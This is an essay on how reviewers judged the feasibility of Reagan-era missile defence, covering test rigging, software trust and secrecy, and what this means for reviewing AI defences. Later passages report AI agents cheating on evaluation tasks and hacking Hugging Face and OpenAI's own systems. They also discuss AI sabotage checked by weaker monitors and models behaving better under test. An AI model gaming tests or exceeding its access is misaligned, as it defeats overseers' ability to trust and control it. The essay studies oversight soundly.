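The two sides' estimates of the power needed for neutral particle beams went from differing more than thirtyfold to differing less than threefold. The April summary said that each weapon's power supply would have to produce 1 GW, while Wood and Canavan said 30 MW. By November, Bloembergen and Patel were estimating 200 MW and had reworded their conclusion, and Canavan accepted that a more energetic beam might need about 80 MW.

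In his closing remarks, Canavan still thought the study's projections were so flawed that they should be redone or removed. Bloembergen and Patel rejected this, but observed that nobody disputed the physics or the equations. The two sides disagreed about the numbers used in the equations, and outsiders could follow the dispute because both sides had published those numbers. The fluoride and particle-beam figures were too pessimistic, as the critics said, although the fluoride error began with a change that SDIO had demanded.

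Other objections concerned the study's scope. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Holmes (1987) complained that the study had overlooked interceptors, the most promising weapons for the 1990s. Seitz, Wood and Canavan made a similar objection to the APS Council's separate statement against early deployment. A month later, in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*, Holmes (1987) urged the society to withdraw the study.

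The complaint about interceptors is correct, so the gap in laser power that the study found is not evidence against a defence that uses rockets. But SDIO was counting on lasers for the third phase of its plan, the only phase meant to eliminate the missile threat. The study therefore still mattered to anyone who hoped for the shield Reagan had described.

Holmes also argued that the group had not justified its estimate of a decade. SDIO agreed, and Petras Avizonis, a member of the study group, agreed in part. He told a newspaper that ten years was an overgeneralisation and that the group had not tried to work out in detail how long each technology would take. He added that no law of basic science ruled the programme out. The criticism still holds, because nobody can work out from the size of a gap in power alone how long it will take to close. The critics differed over the estimate itself.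 Holmes thought that research on some technologies could well reach its goals in less than ten years, but also wrote that SDI scientists had long expected some beam weapons to take at least that long. Wood and Canavan said the group's timescale surprised nobody in the field.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization also complained that the study was already out of date. During the months of preparation and review, its researchers had operated a free-electron laser in visible light, at a wavelength 800 times shorter than before. They had also built an ion source for particle beams that ran continuously and produced 50% more current than a weapon required. Both results addressed problems the group had listed as unsolved, though neither was a weapon.

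### Can reviewers measure the gap for an AI defence?

Reviewers of the Strategic Defense Initiative had to guess how tough Soviet missiles would be, but they could use optics to calculate what laser each guess would require. No physical law allows a similar calculation for AI, so nobody can work out from a model's score on a cybersecurity test how many hospitals it will protect. A reviewer can instead start from the harm that people are prepared to tolerate and work backwards to the defense needed.

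For some claims, the result is a required error rate. If a hospital receives 10,000 malicious emails a year and can tolerate one getting through, its filter may miss no more than 0.01% of them. An AI filter that misses 1% in a realistic trial has a miss rate 100 times too high. The reviewer also has to set a limit on false alarms, since a filter could catch every malicious email by blocking all email. Bloembergen and colleagues set the same requirement for sensors that would detect a missile launch. They considered avoiding false alarms even more important than spotting the missiles, because a false alarm could activate the defence in peacetime.

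Response time is another measure of the gap. In Lohn and Jackson's data, defenders took 100 days to get half of the patches onto about half of computers. If AI let attackers exploit a newly published flaw within a day, defenders would have to work 100 times faster to reach the same number of computers first.

A defence also has to cover enough of the places an attacker might go. Suppose that companies screen a proportion c of orders for synthetic DNA, and that their AI misses a proportion m of the dangerous orders it checks. If dangerous orders are spread evenly among suppliers, the share that gets through is

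L = (1 − c) + c × m

If 80% of orders are screened and the AI misses 1% of the dangerous orders it screens, 20.8% of dangerous orders get through. Cutting the AI's miss rate a thousandfold lowers this only to 20.0%, so the developer could truthfully announce that improvement even though it made almost no difference to safety. The real share could be higher, because a buyer who knows which suppliers do not screen will go straight to them.

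These calculations are useful because critics can change one number and see how the result changes, as Canavan did with the laser's spot. But they are less dependable than the laser calculation because an AI defence may not have a fixed error rate. A filter that misses 1% of today's malicious emails may miss far more once attackers have practised against it. Soviet engineers could also have toughened their missiles, but refitting or replacing them would have taken years, while an attacker can rewrite an email and try again in seconds.

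AI may also improve the attack while the reviewer is measuring the defence, so any figure for the gap needs a date and the names of the models both sides used. The APS study spent about seven months in security review, and SDIO called it a snapshot. A study of AI delayed that long could describe models that attackers and defenders had already replaced.

The size of the gap also does not show how soon it will close. A laser that needs 20 times more power may require an entirely new design. An AI system that makes 100 times too many errors might improve enough with its next version, or it might keep making the few errors that matter most. Past progress offers some guidance, but it cannot support predictions about AI as optics did for lasers.

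The method is weakest for the claim that AI will keep other AI systems aligned. Suppose one system checks the work of a stronger one for sabotage. A reviewer can't set a required error rate without knowing how often the stronger system will attempt sabotage, which may depend on whether it expects to be caught. Measuring the actual error rate requires knowing which attempts the checker missed. Researchers can plant examples of sabotage and count how many the checker finds, but if they can't follow the stronger system's work, they may not be able to tell whether their examples resemble the sabotage it would attempt.

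## What tests and demonstrations can prove

One of the two figures in any feasibility gap is the performance a developer has already demonstrated, and reviewers usually have to take it from the developer's own trials. Some trials establish far more than others. A demonstration shows that the equipment worked at least once under conditions the developer chose. In a test, the equipment could fail to meet a standard set beforehand. Operational evidence comes from use against a real opponent, who chooses the conditions and wants the equipment to fail.

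An army crew that shoots down a dummy warhead arriving at a known time on a known path has given a demonstration. The exercise becomes a test if the crew does not know when the warhead is coming or which of ten objects it is, and has agreed in advance how many hits out of twenty would count as success. Evidence from real use of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defense program, would have required a nuclear war. This led a member of one of the program's own advisory panels to conclude in 1985 that nobody could ever trust its software.

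### Parnas's argument about software

David Parnas was a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In May 1985 SDIO asked him to join the computing panel that became the Eastport Study Group, at $1,000 a day, as he recalled in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988). He resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* described him as the first scientist known to have quit a job with SDIO. His critics told the newspaper that he had judged an undeveloped idea too hastily, and that the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them.

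Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, published the eight essays he had submitted with his resignation. Their central argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can try the system under realistic conditions before a war.
2. Large programs become reliable only when people use them under realistic conditions and fix what goes wrong.
3. A nuclear war would end too quickly for anyone to fix the program during it.

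If all three are true, the software's first real use would come before anyone had good reason to trust it. Parnas did not need to show that it would fail, because Reagan wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and no government would treat them as obsolete if the shield might not work.

The premise about realistic trials is hard to dispute. Such a trial would need hundreds of missile launches, nuclear explosions in space and whatever countermeasures the Soviet Union had kept secret. Engineers who tested Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, fired only one or two missiles at it at a time, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. They could simulate bigger attacks, but engineers normally check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real events, and nobody could do that for a nuclear battle.

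Small trials of software are also a poor guide to large ones. Parnas pointed out that in older branches of engineering, a small change in input usually causes a small change in output. A bridge that carries ten trucks, and then twenty, will almost certainly carry fifteen, but a program that tracks 1,000 objects may fail at 1,025 because a programmer reserved too little memory. Engineers also can't test every case. OTA cited a calculation that checking every addition an eight-digit pocket calculator can do, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

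Statistics can partly solve this problem. If a program has a probability p of failing catastrophically in a randomly chosen battle, its chance of surviving n battles is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000, a program survives 3,000 battles in a row only about 5% of the time. Computers can simulate that many battles, and 3,000 without a catastrophic failure would be good evidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. But the calculation assumes that the real battle comes from the same range as the simulated ones, and the Soviet Union would have had strong reason to choose one outside that range.

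Parnas supported the premise about use with his own experience. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to correct software, and programmers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. OTA quoted Bell Laboratories engineers who wrote that, despite rigorous tests, new telephone software had about one error per thousand lines when it entered service. At that rate, the ten million lines the Pentagon expected for SDI would have contained 10,000 errors. Most would have been harmless, and Parnas thought counting errors was a distraction from whether any serious ones remained.

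However, NASA's programs for working out which way a satellite was pointing were exceptions. They ran to between 50,000 and 125,000 lines, and each had to work when it was needed. OTA explained that NASA's programmers started from the design of an earlier program and reused many of its parts. The premise should therefore apply only to large programs that have no close predecessor. It still applied to SDI's software, because nobody had built a defence against missiles in the boost phase.

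OTA compared SDI with Safeguard and the long-distance telephone network on the features that lead people to trust a large system:

| What builds trust | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of heavy use | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
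| Similar earlier systems to learn from | Yes | Yes | No |

Changing requirements would have made the other problems worse. Each new Soviet countermeasure could force programmers to change the software, and each change could add errors and make earlier test results out of date. OTA thought the software might never pass even its more realistic peacetime tests.

### How likely was a catastrophic failure?

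OTA concluded in 1988 that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure (a loss of at least 90% of performance) the first time the system was used in a real war. It explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously. After newspapers reported that the system was likely to fail, the directors of OTA and SDIO wrote a joint letter saying that a significant probability did not mean failure was likely. *The Strategic Defense Initiative: Myth and Reality* (1988), a paper defending the programme, cited this letter as evidence that the chance of failure was remote. That understates the risk OTA described, since OTA considered the chance large enough to take seriously.

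OTA accepted that doubt about whether the software would work might be tolerable in SDIO's first phase. That phase was meant only to make Soviet planners less confident, and they could not be sure that the software would fail.

SDIO replied that it could test the software adequately and that the problems were manageable. It added that the United States had already deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system without testing either as a complete system. Aegis is the closer comparison because it also coordinates sensors and weapons. But its crews can practise at sea against real aircraft and missiles, and OTA noted that its designers had not faced all of SDI's constraints at once.

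The Eastport Study Group explained why people can trust missiles even though nobody has fired them all at once. One missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect roughly the same proportion to hit in a war. (With only 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%.) The United States also has several kinds of nuclear weapon, so a countermeasure against one leaves the others usable.

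This reasoning does not carry over to a shield whose parts constantly depend on one another, and the group criticised SDI's contractors for proposing such shields. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, for less than 5% of the cost. The group preferred a looser, decentralised design, in which small clusters of satellites would make most decisions themselves and use information from other clusters only when it was available. Two clusters might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the group estimated that tight coordination would have improved performance by only about 20%. With the looser design, engineers could test one small part of the system and infer how the rest would perform, and could also feed simulated attacks to satellites already in orbit.

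The proposal was a serious answer to Parnas, because it made small trials more informative. OTA still had doubts, and noted that the group had not released the analysis behind the 20% figure. Satellites that shared less information would have to track more objects and perhaps identify decoys themselves, which would make their software more complicated. Decentralisation also would not protect against every shared fault. If all the groups of satellites ran much the same program, a decoy that fooled one would probably fool them all, and no peacetime trial could include a decoy that the Soviet Union had kept hidden.

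### What computer-checked proofs change

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. To prove a program correct, someone writes a precise specification of what it should do and shows that the program meets it for every possible input. Parnas devoted an essay to this method and rejected it for SDI. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. He thought long proofs were unreliable because only their authors read them. He also knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer when its hardware failed.

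Two of these objections are now much weaker. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. A computer checked every step, so nobody had to rely on a human reader to find errors. AI can now write much of such a proof, which reduces the labour that once made the method impractical for most software.

Parnas's objection about specifications still holds. A proof might show that a program never sends two interceptors after the same object, but it cannot show that the object is a warhead unless someone has correctly described how every Soviet warhead and decoy will look to the sensors. Ordinary software is often easier to specify. Programmers can state that a program must never read memory outside the area set aside for it, without predicting anything about the attacker. A proof that the software obeyed this rule would have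 ruled out Heartbleed. No comparable specification exists for an AI filter that must recognise deceptive emails, because nobody can write down exactly what makes them deceptive.

### The X-ray laser

Engineers could at least test individual weapons. Physicists at the Livermore laboratory tested the X-ray laser in underground nuclear explosions and disagreed about what the results meant.

In December 1983 Edward Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for nuclear design, drafted a letter correcting this, in which he called the agreement "qualitative" and explained that many questions about the physics remained. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that the letter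 not be sent, and Woodruff didn't send it. Batzel later said that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He suggested that one device "the size of an executive desk" could shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had yet run a nuclear test of the concept. Woodruff drafted another correction, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send it, but Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours.

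Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. In a later grievance letter, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), he complained that Teller and their colleague Lowell Wood had given "overly optimistic, technically incorrect statements" to the country's highest policymakers. The newspaper reported that its promising results had helped the laboratory win more federal money for laser research.

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated, and its *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) gave Woodruff only limited support. Sixteen days after the date on his first unsent correction, Woodruff had himself written to Keyworth and others in a memorandum that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The laboratory's official presentations had included claims much like Teller's, and its scientists disagreed about whether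 Teller's statements were accurate. The Scientist (1989) reported that Representative Pete Stark called GAO's investigation biased and misleading and asked the agency to retract it, but GAO refused.

The laboratory's managers made similar claims, but this does not show that the claims were right. GAO could not find an accepted threshold, such as 80%, at which agreement with a prediction stopped being "qualitative" and became "quantitative", so two physicists could describe the same result differently without either being clearly wrong. The laboratory's forecasts were just as imprecise. Between June 1982 and February 1983, its estimated date for reaching its original brightness goal slipped by a few years. When a House committee asked Batzel in 1986 about the desk-sized weapon, which nobody had tested, he said that "there are no data" to support it. He later told GAO that no data refuted it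 either.

To check the results, an outsider would have needed the predictions that physicists recorded before each explosion, the measurements, and an estimate of the instruments' errors. The error estimate mattered because GAO (1986) had found that Livermore's own scientists questioned the accuracy of some of the data and rearranged some of the equipment, although the instruments had no design flaw. All of this information was classified. In the public version of its 1988 report, GAO replaced the important figures with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future".

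### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In June 1984, after three misses, a ground-launched interceptor in the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment found a dummy warhead in space and destroyed it by collision. The Office of Technology Assessment later took the experiment as evidence that engineers could design such an interceptor to home in on objects "under favorable conditions".

In 1993 four unnamed former officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon had rigged the test as part of a campaign to deceive the Soviet Union, and that it had also misled Congress. They thought the campaign helped persuade Soviet leaders to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*.

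GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed a plan to deceive the Soviet Union by making a near miss look like a hit. The plan covered the first two test flights, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target, but GAO found that it did not interfere with the interceptor. Records of the fourth flight showed that the interceptor had used its own infrared sensor, with no homing beacon on the target, and that the collision had destroyed the target without help from an explosive charge.

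The hit was therefore real, but the Army had also made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, and it concluded that the Army and the Defense Department had not misrepresented the result. But the department had not told Congress about the deception plan or the brighter target. Members of Congress deciding whether to fund interceptors needed to know how bright the target was compared with a Soviet warhead, and they did not learn until ten years later that it had been made brighter.

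One hit is also weak evidence of reliability. An interceptor that succeeds only a quarter of the time has a 68% chance of hitting at least once in four flights. The Army had shown that an interceptor could hit a warhead in space, which sceptics could reasonably have doubted before 1984, but not how often one would hit an ordinary warhead among decoys.

### Patriot in the Gulf War

The Patriot missile gave reviewers a combat record to examine, which SDI never did. The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later modified it to stop short-range missiles. In early 1991 Patriot crews in Saudi Arabia and Israel fired at Iraqi Scuds. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged.

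Estimates of Patriot's success fell after the Gulf War. The Army claimed success against about 80% of the Scuds engaged in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then lowered these figures to about 70% and 40% in 1992. When GAO reviewed the evidence that September, the Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead in about 25% of engagements. GAO found the strongest evidence, such as a damaged Scud with Patriot fragments in it or radar data showing debris after the explosion, in only about 9%.

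GAO concluded that nobody had the data to say how well Patriot had performed, not that Patriot had failed in the other 91%. Portable recorders could have stored the radar data, but American commanders did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Investigators often did not reach the places where Scuds had landed until days or weeks later.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and concluded that the Patriot's success rate against Scuds was below 10% and possibly zero. Critics objected that a Scud travels more than 50 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, so a camera could easily miss the moment of interception. That is a good reason not to measure narrow misses from video, but a weaker defence of the Army's figures, because a camera can still record a warhead exploding on the ground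 after the Patriot has detonated.

Some of the fall from 98% came from a change in what people were counting. In 1992 Army general Robert Drolet told Congress that by "intercepted" Bush had meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. By that standard, a Patriot could intercept a Scud and leave its warhead intact.

The war also illustrated Parnas's point about software. Patriot's computer measured time in tenths of a second and made a tiny rounding error each time it converted them to seconds, and the error grew the longer the system stayed on. Its designers had not expected crews to run it continuously for days. Israeli crews, who did use recorders, warned the Army on 11 February that Patriot became less accurate after eight hours. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and its clock was wrong by about a third of a second. The battery's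 radar searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud, and the battery never fired. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers, and corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Patriot's programmers found and repaired the fault in about two weeks because people were using the system, but SDI's programmers would not have had that long to repair one.

### Rules for judging a developer's evidence

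A developer should state what would count as failure before the trial begins, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards to suit the result. Livermore's physicists had no agreed meaning for "quantitative", and "intercepted" covered anything from a destroyed warhead to a near miss. For an AI email filter, the developer might agree that the filter fails if it misses more than one malicious email in 10,000 or blocks more than one genuine email in 1,000.

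The trial should also use a target that nobody has adjusted to help the defence. Engineers have good reasons to start with easy targets, as the Army did in 1984 with a brightened warhead, but hitting such a target does not show that the defence can hit an ordinary warhead. AI developers can make a trial easier in less visible ways, for instance by leaving skilled attackers out of a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). An AI model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

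Someone other than the developer should play the attacker. The US Office of Technology Assessment found that the Strategic Defense Initiative had spent very little on designing, building and testing decoys for its interceptors to face. The attacking team needs enough time and money to find the defence's weak points, and its members should be rewarded when the defence fails. They should also be free to change their methods during the trial, since a real attacker would.

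Finally, outsiders need the raw data from every trial, including the failures. A reader who heard only about the Army's fourth flight would think its interceptor had succeeded in its only attempt, when it had succeeded once in four. The developer has to arrange the recording in advance. The Army found that the recorders would not have shut Patriot down after all, but only after the Gulf War, when it was too late to collect the data.

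## Reviewers and secret information

Outsiders often cannot get the raw data from a developer's trials because some of it is secret, as Livermore's measurements of the X-ray laser were. A restricted input is information that a reviewer may use but not publish because it is classified, commercially confidential or dangerous. Governments and companies usually share it on the condition that they can read the reviewer's text before it is published and remove parts of it or, in some cases, block publication.

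The APS and OTA both accepted this bargain in order to review SDI. Both then waited months for the Pentagon to clear their reports, and both lost material about how the Soviet Union might respond to a missile shield.

### The physicists' bargain

When the APS Council approved a study of beam weapons in November 1983, it hoped the authors could see classified work. A month later the Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, encouraged the idea, writing that such a study could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims", according to AIP. By June 1985 SDIO's director, James Abrahamson, had promised to cooperate. In return for access, the physicists agreed to submit their report to the Defense Department, Yoo wrote in *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper.

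On 25 September 1986 the physicists sent Abrahamson more than 800 typed pages that they believed contained nothing classified. In December SDIO told them that about half of the material was classified. Just before Christmas the physicists and SDIO went through the text paragraph by paragraph. The physicists then rewrote the passages SDIO objected to, in many cases by using their own calculations or citing published work. Any competent physicist, including a Soviet one, could therefore have derived or looked up some of the supposedly secret material.

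At the end of January SDIO's Louis Marquet said the report would probably come out in a couple of weeks. Instead it went to lawyers and classification officials at SDIO, the State and Energy departments, the three military services and the office of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. On 21 March Patel, the study's co-chairman, received a censored version. He and his colleagues rejected it because they thought the missing passages were crucial to the report's integrity. After negotiations the Pentagon restored some of them, and the society released the report on 23 April 1987.

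Pake, who chaired the review committee, called the remaining deletions "small but significant". They affected a tiny fraction of the text. He thought the only serious loss was that the authors could not discuss some of the attacker's countermeasures in detail.

Several members of the study group blamed politics for the delay. They told Yoo anonymously that Pentagon security experts had cleared the report a week before Weinberger's office declared parts of it "problematic and unpublishable". They also said that Abrahamson had written to the office urging it to release the report. They suspected Weinberger of holding back a critical study while Congress was deciding SDI's budget. An SDIO spokesman denied this but would not say who was reviewing the text.

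The budget does provide a motive for obstruction, and secrecy alone does not easily explain the delay if SDIO, which knew the technology best, wanted the report out. But the review may also just have been slow. One member of the study group told AIP that the report took a long time to make the rounds because nobody wants to read 800 pages. If the agreement had set a deadline and required a written reason for each deletion, outsiders would have had some way to tell obstruction from slowness.

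### Three missing chapters

Congress ordered OTA to write classified and unclassified versions of a study of SDI. OTA delivered the classified version at the end of August 1987, then found that the bureaucracy moved very slowly and sometimes not at all. SDIO stepped in that November, and its staff helped OTA revise the whole report until both agreed that none of it was classified. The Defense Department accepted the first nine chapters but would not release the last three.

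The public version of the Office of Technology Assessment report appeared in May 1988 with a placeholder for each missing chapter, and Princeton University's online copy still has only placeholders for those chapters. Chapter 10 dealt with ways to get past a defence without destroying any of it. Chapters 11 and 12 covered attacks on the defence itself, including what might happen if both superpowers had similar systems in orbit.

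The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) considered these chapters too general to help an enemy. In the report's preface, it argued that withholding them kept no new information from potential adversaries. "Rather, it stifles rational public debate", OTA wrote. It printed the chapters' tables of contents and put their main conclusions in the summary. Readers could learn that OTA expected nuclear-armed rockets to threaten SDI's satellites and that SDIO expected to be able to protect them, but without the analysis they had little basis for deciding who was right.

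The government's own first study had left the same gap. The Fletcher panel produced classified reports on six subjects, including countermeasures and tactics. The public got an overview, *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study*.

### Is access worth the price?

The argument for accepting the bargain has three premises:

1. Some facts that bear on whether a defence will work are secret.
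2. A reviewer who has not seen them cannot rule out that one of them would overturn the review's conclusion.
3. A reviewer who has seen them can check, and can tell the public the answer without revealing the facts.

Pake used his position to tell the APS Council that the study's basic conclusions "will not be invalidated by any existing information not available to the public". This meant SDIO could not simply reply that its critics did not know about the secret work.

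The strength of an assurance like Pake's depends on how much the reviewer saw. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that some secret fact would overturn the conclusion. If reviewers saw all the files and had a 90% chance of noticing and reporting such a fact, their assurance lowers that 20% to about 2%. If there was only a 50% chance that the files they saw contained the fact, their assurance lowers it only to about 12%. Reviewers may not know whether they saw all the files, because a developer can leave one out without mentioning it.

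Secret information is also less likely to change a review's conclusion when the technology falls far short of what is needed. The study group estimated that excimer lasers were 10,000 times too weak, so readers did not need much faith in Pake to doubt that the Pentagon was hiding an improvement that large. OTA's conclusions about whether satellites would survive an attack had no such margin, and a secret advance in shielding or manoeuvring might have changed them.

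The argument against the bargain starts from what officials are likely to remove:

1. Whether a defence works depends on how the attacker responds.
2. Officials who check a text for secrets are especially likely to cut details of that response.
3. Readers can check only the reasoning that is left.

If these premises are true, readers lose the part of the review they most need to check. The second premise fits both the APS and OTA reports. Pake's point that the cuts were tiny does not refute the argument, because a page about a cheap decoy could matter more than fifty pages about mirrors. The cuts may also make the defence look better than it is, since they remove material about its weaknesses.

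Checks by readers were valuable in the APS case, where Canavan and Wood could challenge the study's figures because the figures were in print. Reviewers with access to secrets still make mistakes, and the security review led to the error about the fluoride laser.

Pake's assurance and OTA's complaint are compatible. Pake could tell readers that no secret laser would change the study's conclusion, but he could not help them check whether the study group had misjudged a countermeasure that the Pentagon would not let it describe.

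### The case for secrecy

*Balancing Congressional Needs for Classified Information* (Page, 1993), a study of SDI written at the US Naval Academy, lists the government's reasons for withholding military information. Secrecy can preserve a technological lead, keep weapons from spreading and make surprise possible. A government can also trade a secret to an ally for concessions, but only while it remains secret. Page added that members of Congress might use a minor early setback to argue that a whole programme had failed.

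These reasons apply especially to countermeasures. Soviet engineers could have thought of a dozen ways to attack a missile shield without knowing which would work. They might have learned which from a careful American analysis and avoided years of experiments. The United States might then have needed years to redesign and replace its satellites. Nobody can take back a published analysis, and a physicist who wanted to publish one might have been a poor judge of what Soviet engineers already knew.

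OTA answered that the chapters contained nothing new to the Soviet Union. SDIO agreed that the text was unclassified, which is good evidence for this, since SDIO had the most to lose if OTA was wrong. But the public could not check OTA's answer either, because they would have needed to read the chapters.

Page doubted that national security explained most of the secrecy. He concluded that giving information to Congress rarely posed more than a "minuscule threat", and that the two branches of government were mainly fighting over political power. He quoted Elliott Kennel, a physicist who had worked on SDI and thought that keeping "all the technical data under wraps" made it easy to keep the money coming.

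The evidence that secrecy protected SDI's budget is mixed. In March 1992 someone at the Pentagon leaked that an interceptor had missed its target in a secret test, and Congress still gave SDI about as much money as the year before. Secrecy could also hurt the programme. The General Accounting Office reported that it had found no proof that SDI's technical problems were close to being solved. The Pentagon objected, but the auditors replied that it had given them no convincing evidence to the contrary.

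### What is secret about AI?

Reviewers of AI defences face several kinds of restricted input, and some become safe to publish much sooner than others.

| Restricted input | Who could exploit it | When it becomes safer to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures to SDI | The Soviet Union, over years | Once Soviet engineers knew of them |
| Unpatched software flaws | Almost any skilled attacker, within days | After most users have installed the patch |
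| Hazardous biological data | People with the laboratory skills to use it | Possibly never |
| Details of an unreleased AI model | Mainly competitors | Partly when the model comes out |

The case for secrecy is stronger for an unpatched flaw than it was for most of SDI's countermeasures. A Soviet engineer who read about a decoy still had to build it, while an attacker who reads about a flaw may be able to use it the same day. But a flaw becomes safer to publish as people install the patch. A recipe for making a virus more contagious may remain dangerous for decades because there is no patch for it, so a reviewer cannot promise to publish it later.

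Protecting commercial secrets is a weaker reason for withholding information, because publishing them mostly harms the company. It can still be a legitimate reason, since a company that expected reviewers to reveal its training methods to competitors would probably stop giving reviewers access.

AI companies generally protect their secrets with confidentiality agreements, which puts them in a stronger position than SDIO was in. SDIO needed other departments to clear the APS report, and at times it sided with the reviewers against them. A single AI company can hold the secrets, hope for a good verdict and decide what the reviewer may publish.

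METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked under such an agreement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI let METR use the model and read its unedited reasoning. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had accepted the same approval requirement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

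Part of the verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol required the kind of trust that Pake had asked for. METR normally estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

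METR defended the arrangement as a way to work out how outside evaluation should be done before adding the friction of formal oversight. Access has also let METR find a mistake that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR called the published claim inaccurate and said it expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had also seen the survey's questions. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so the survey was a poor way to establish that a risk is very low.

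Anthropic could have vetoed that review but did not, and it removed nothing, even though METR had concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. This is encouraging, but readers see only the reviews that companies allow. If reviewers write ten reports, three of them unfavourable, and companies block two of those three, the public sees eight reports with only one unfavourable.

### Remedies

One remedy is to let reviewers study the secrets on the developer's premises. Several SDI reviewers held security clearances, and METR's investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 was a close equivalent. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They reported that, apart from the redactions they noted,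 OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But the investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so the statement about redactions cannot reassure readers about those events.

Reviewers can also give different people access to different amounts of information. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", to reduce leaks. Researchers who tested DNA-screening software have shared their data in tiers for a similar reason.

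For the most dangerous experiments, outsiders may be able to check the work without repeating it. OpenAI arranged such a review before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff retrained the model to test how dangerous a malicious user could make it in areas such as biology and hacking. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results and recommending improvements. This approach avoids creating a second dangerous model, but the assessors must rely on the experiments the company ran.

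Delayed publication works well for information that only needs to stay secret for a limited time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing delays disclosing software flaws to give people time to fix them. METR can freely publish any part of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depends only on information that is now public. Reviewers should agree on the length of the delay beforehand, because otherwise officials or companies can extend it for as long as the findings are inconvenient. The delay can be short. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's survey 11 days after sending the company the final drafts.

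A reviewer can publish a list of what it withheld with little harm to the developer. After METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, staff member Lucas Sato told readers that the cuts included details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. OTA did something similar in 1988 when it listed the contents of its missing chapters.

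METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) went further. Anthropic had written a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 models might sabotage people's work, and gave METR both the full and redacted texts. The public version marked every redaction. METR judged how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing evidence about how its models differed in ability. Anthropic then told readers what kind of evidence it had given METR, and METR said this evidence was the only removed material that mattered to its assessment.

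If the Pentagon had handled the APS report this way, readers would at least have known which arguments about countermeasures were incomplete, and an outsider who had read the full text would have told them whether the gaps mattered.

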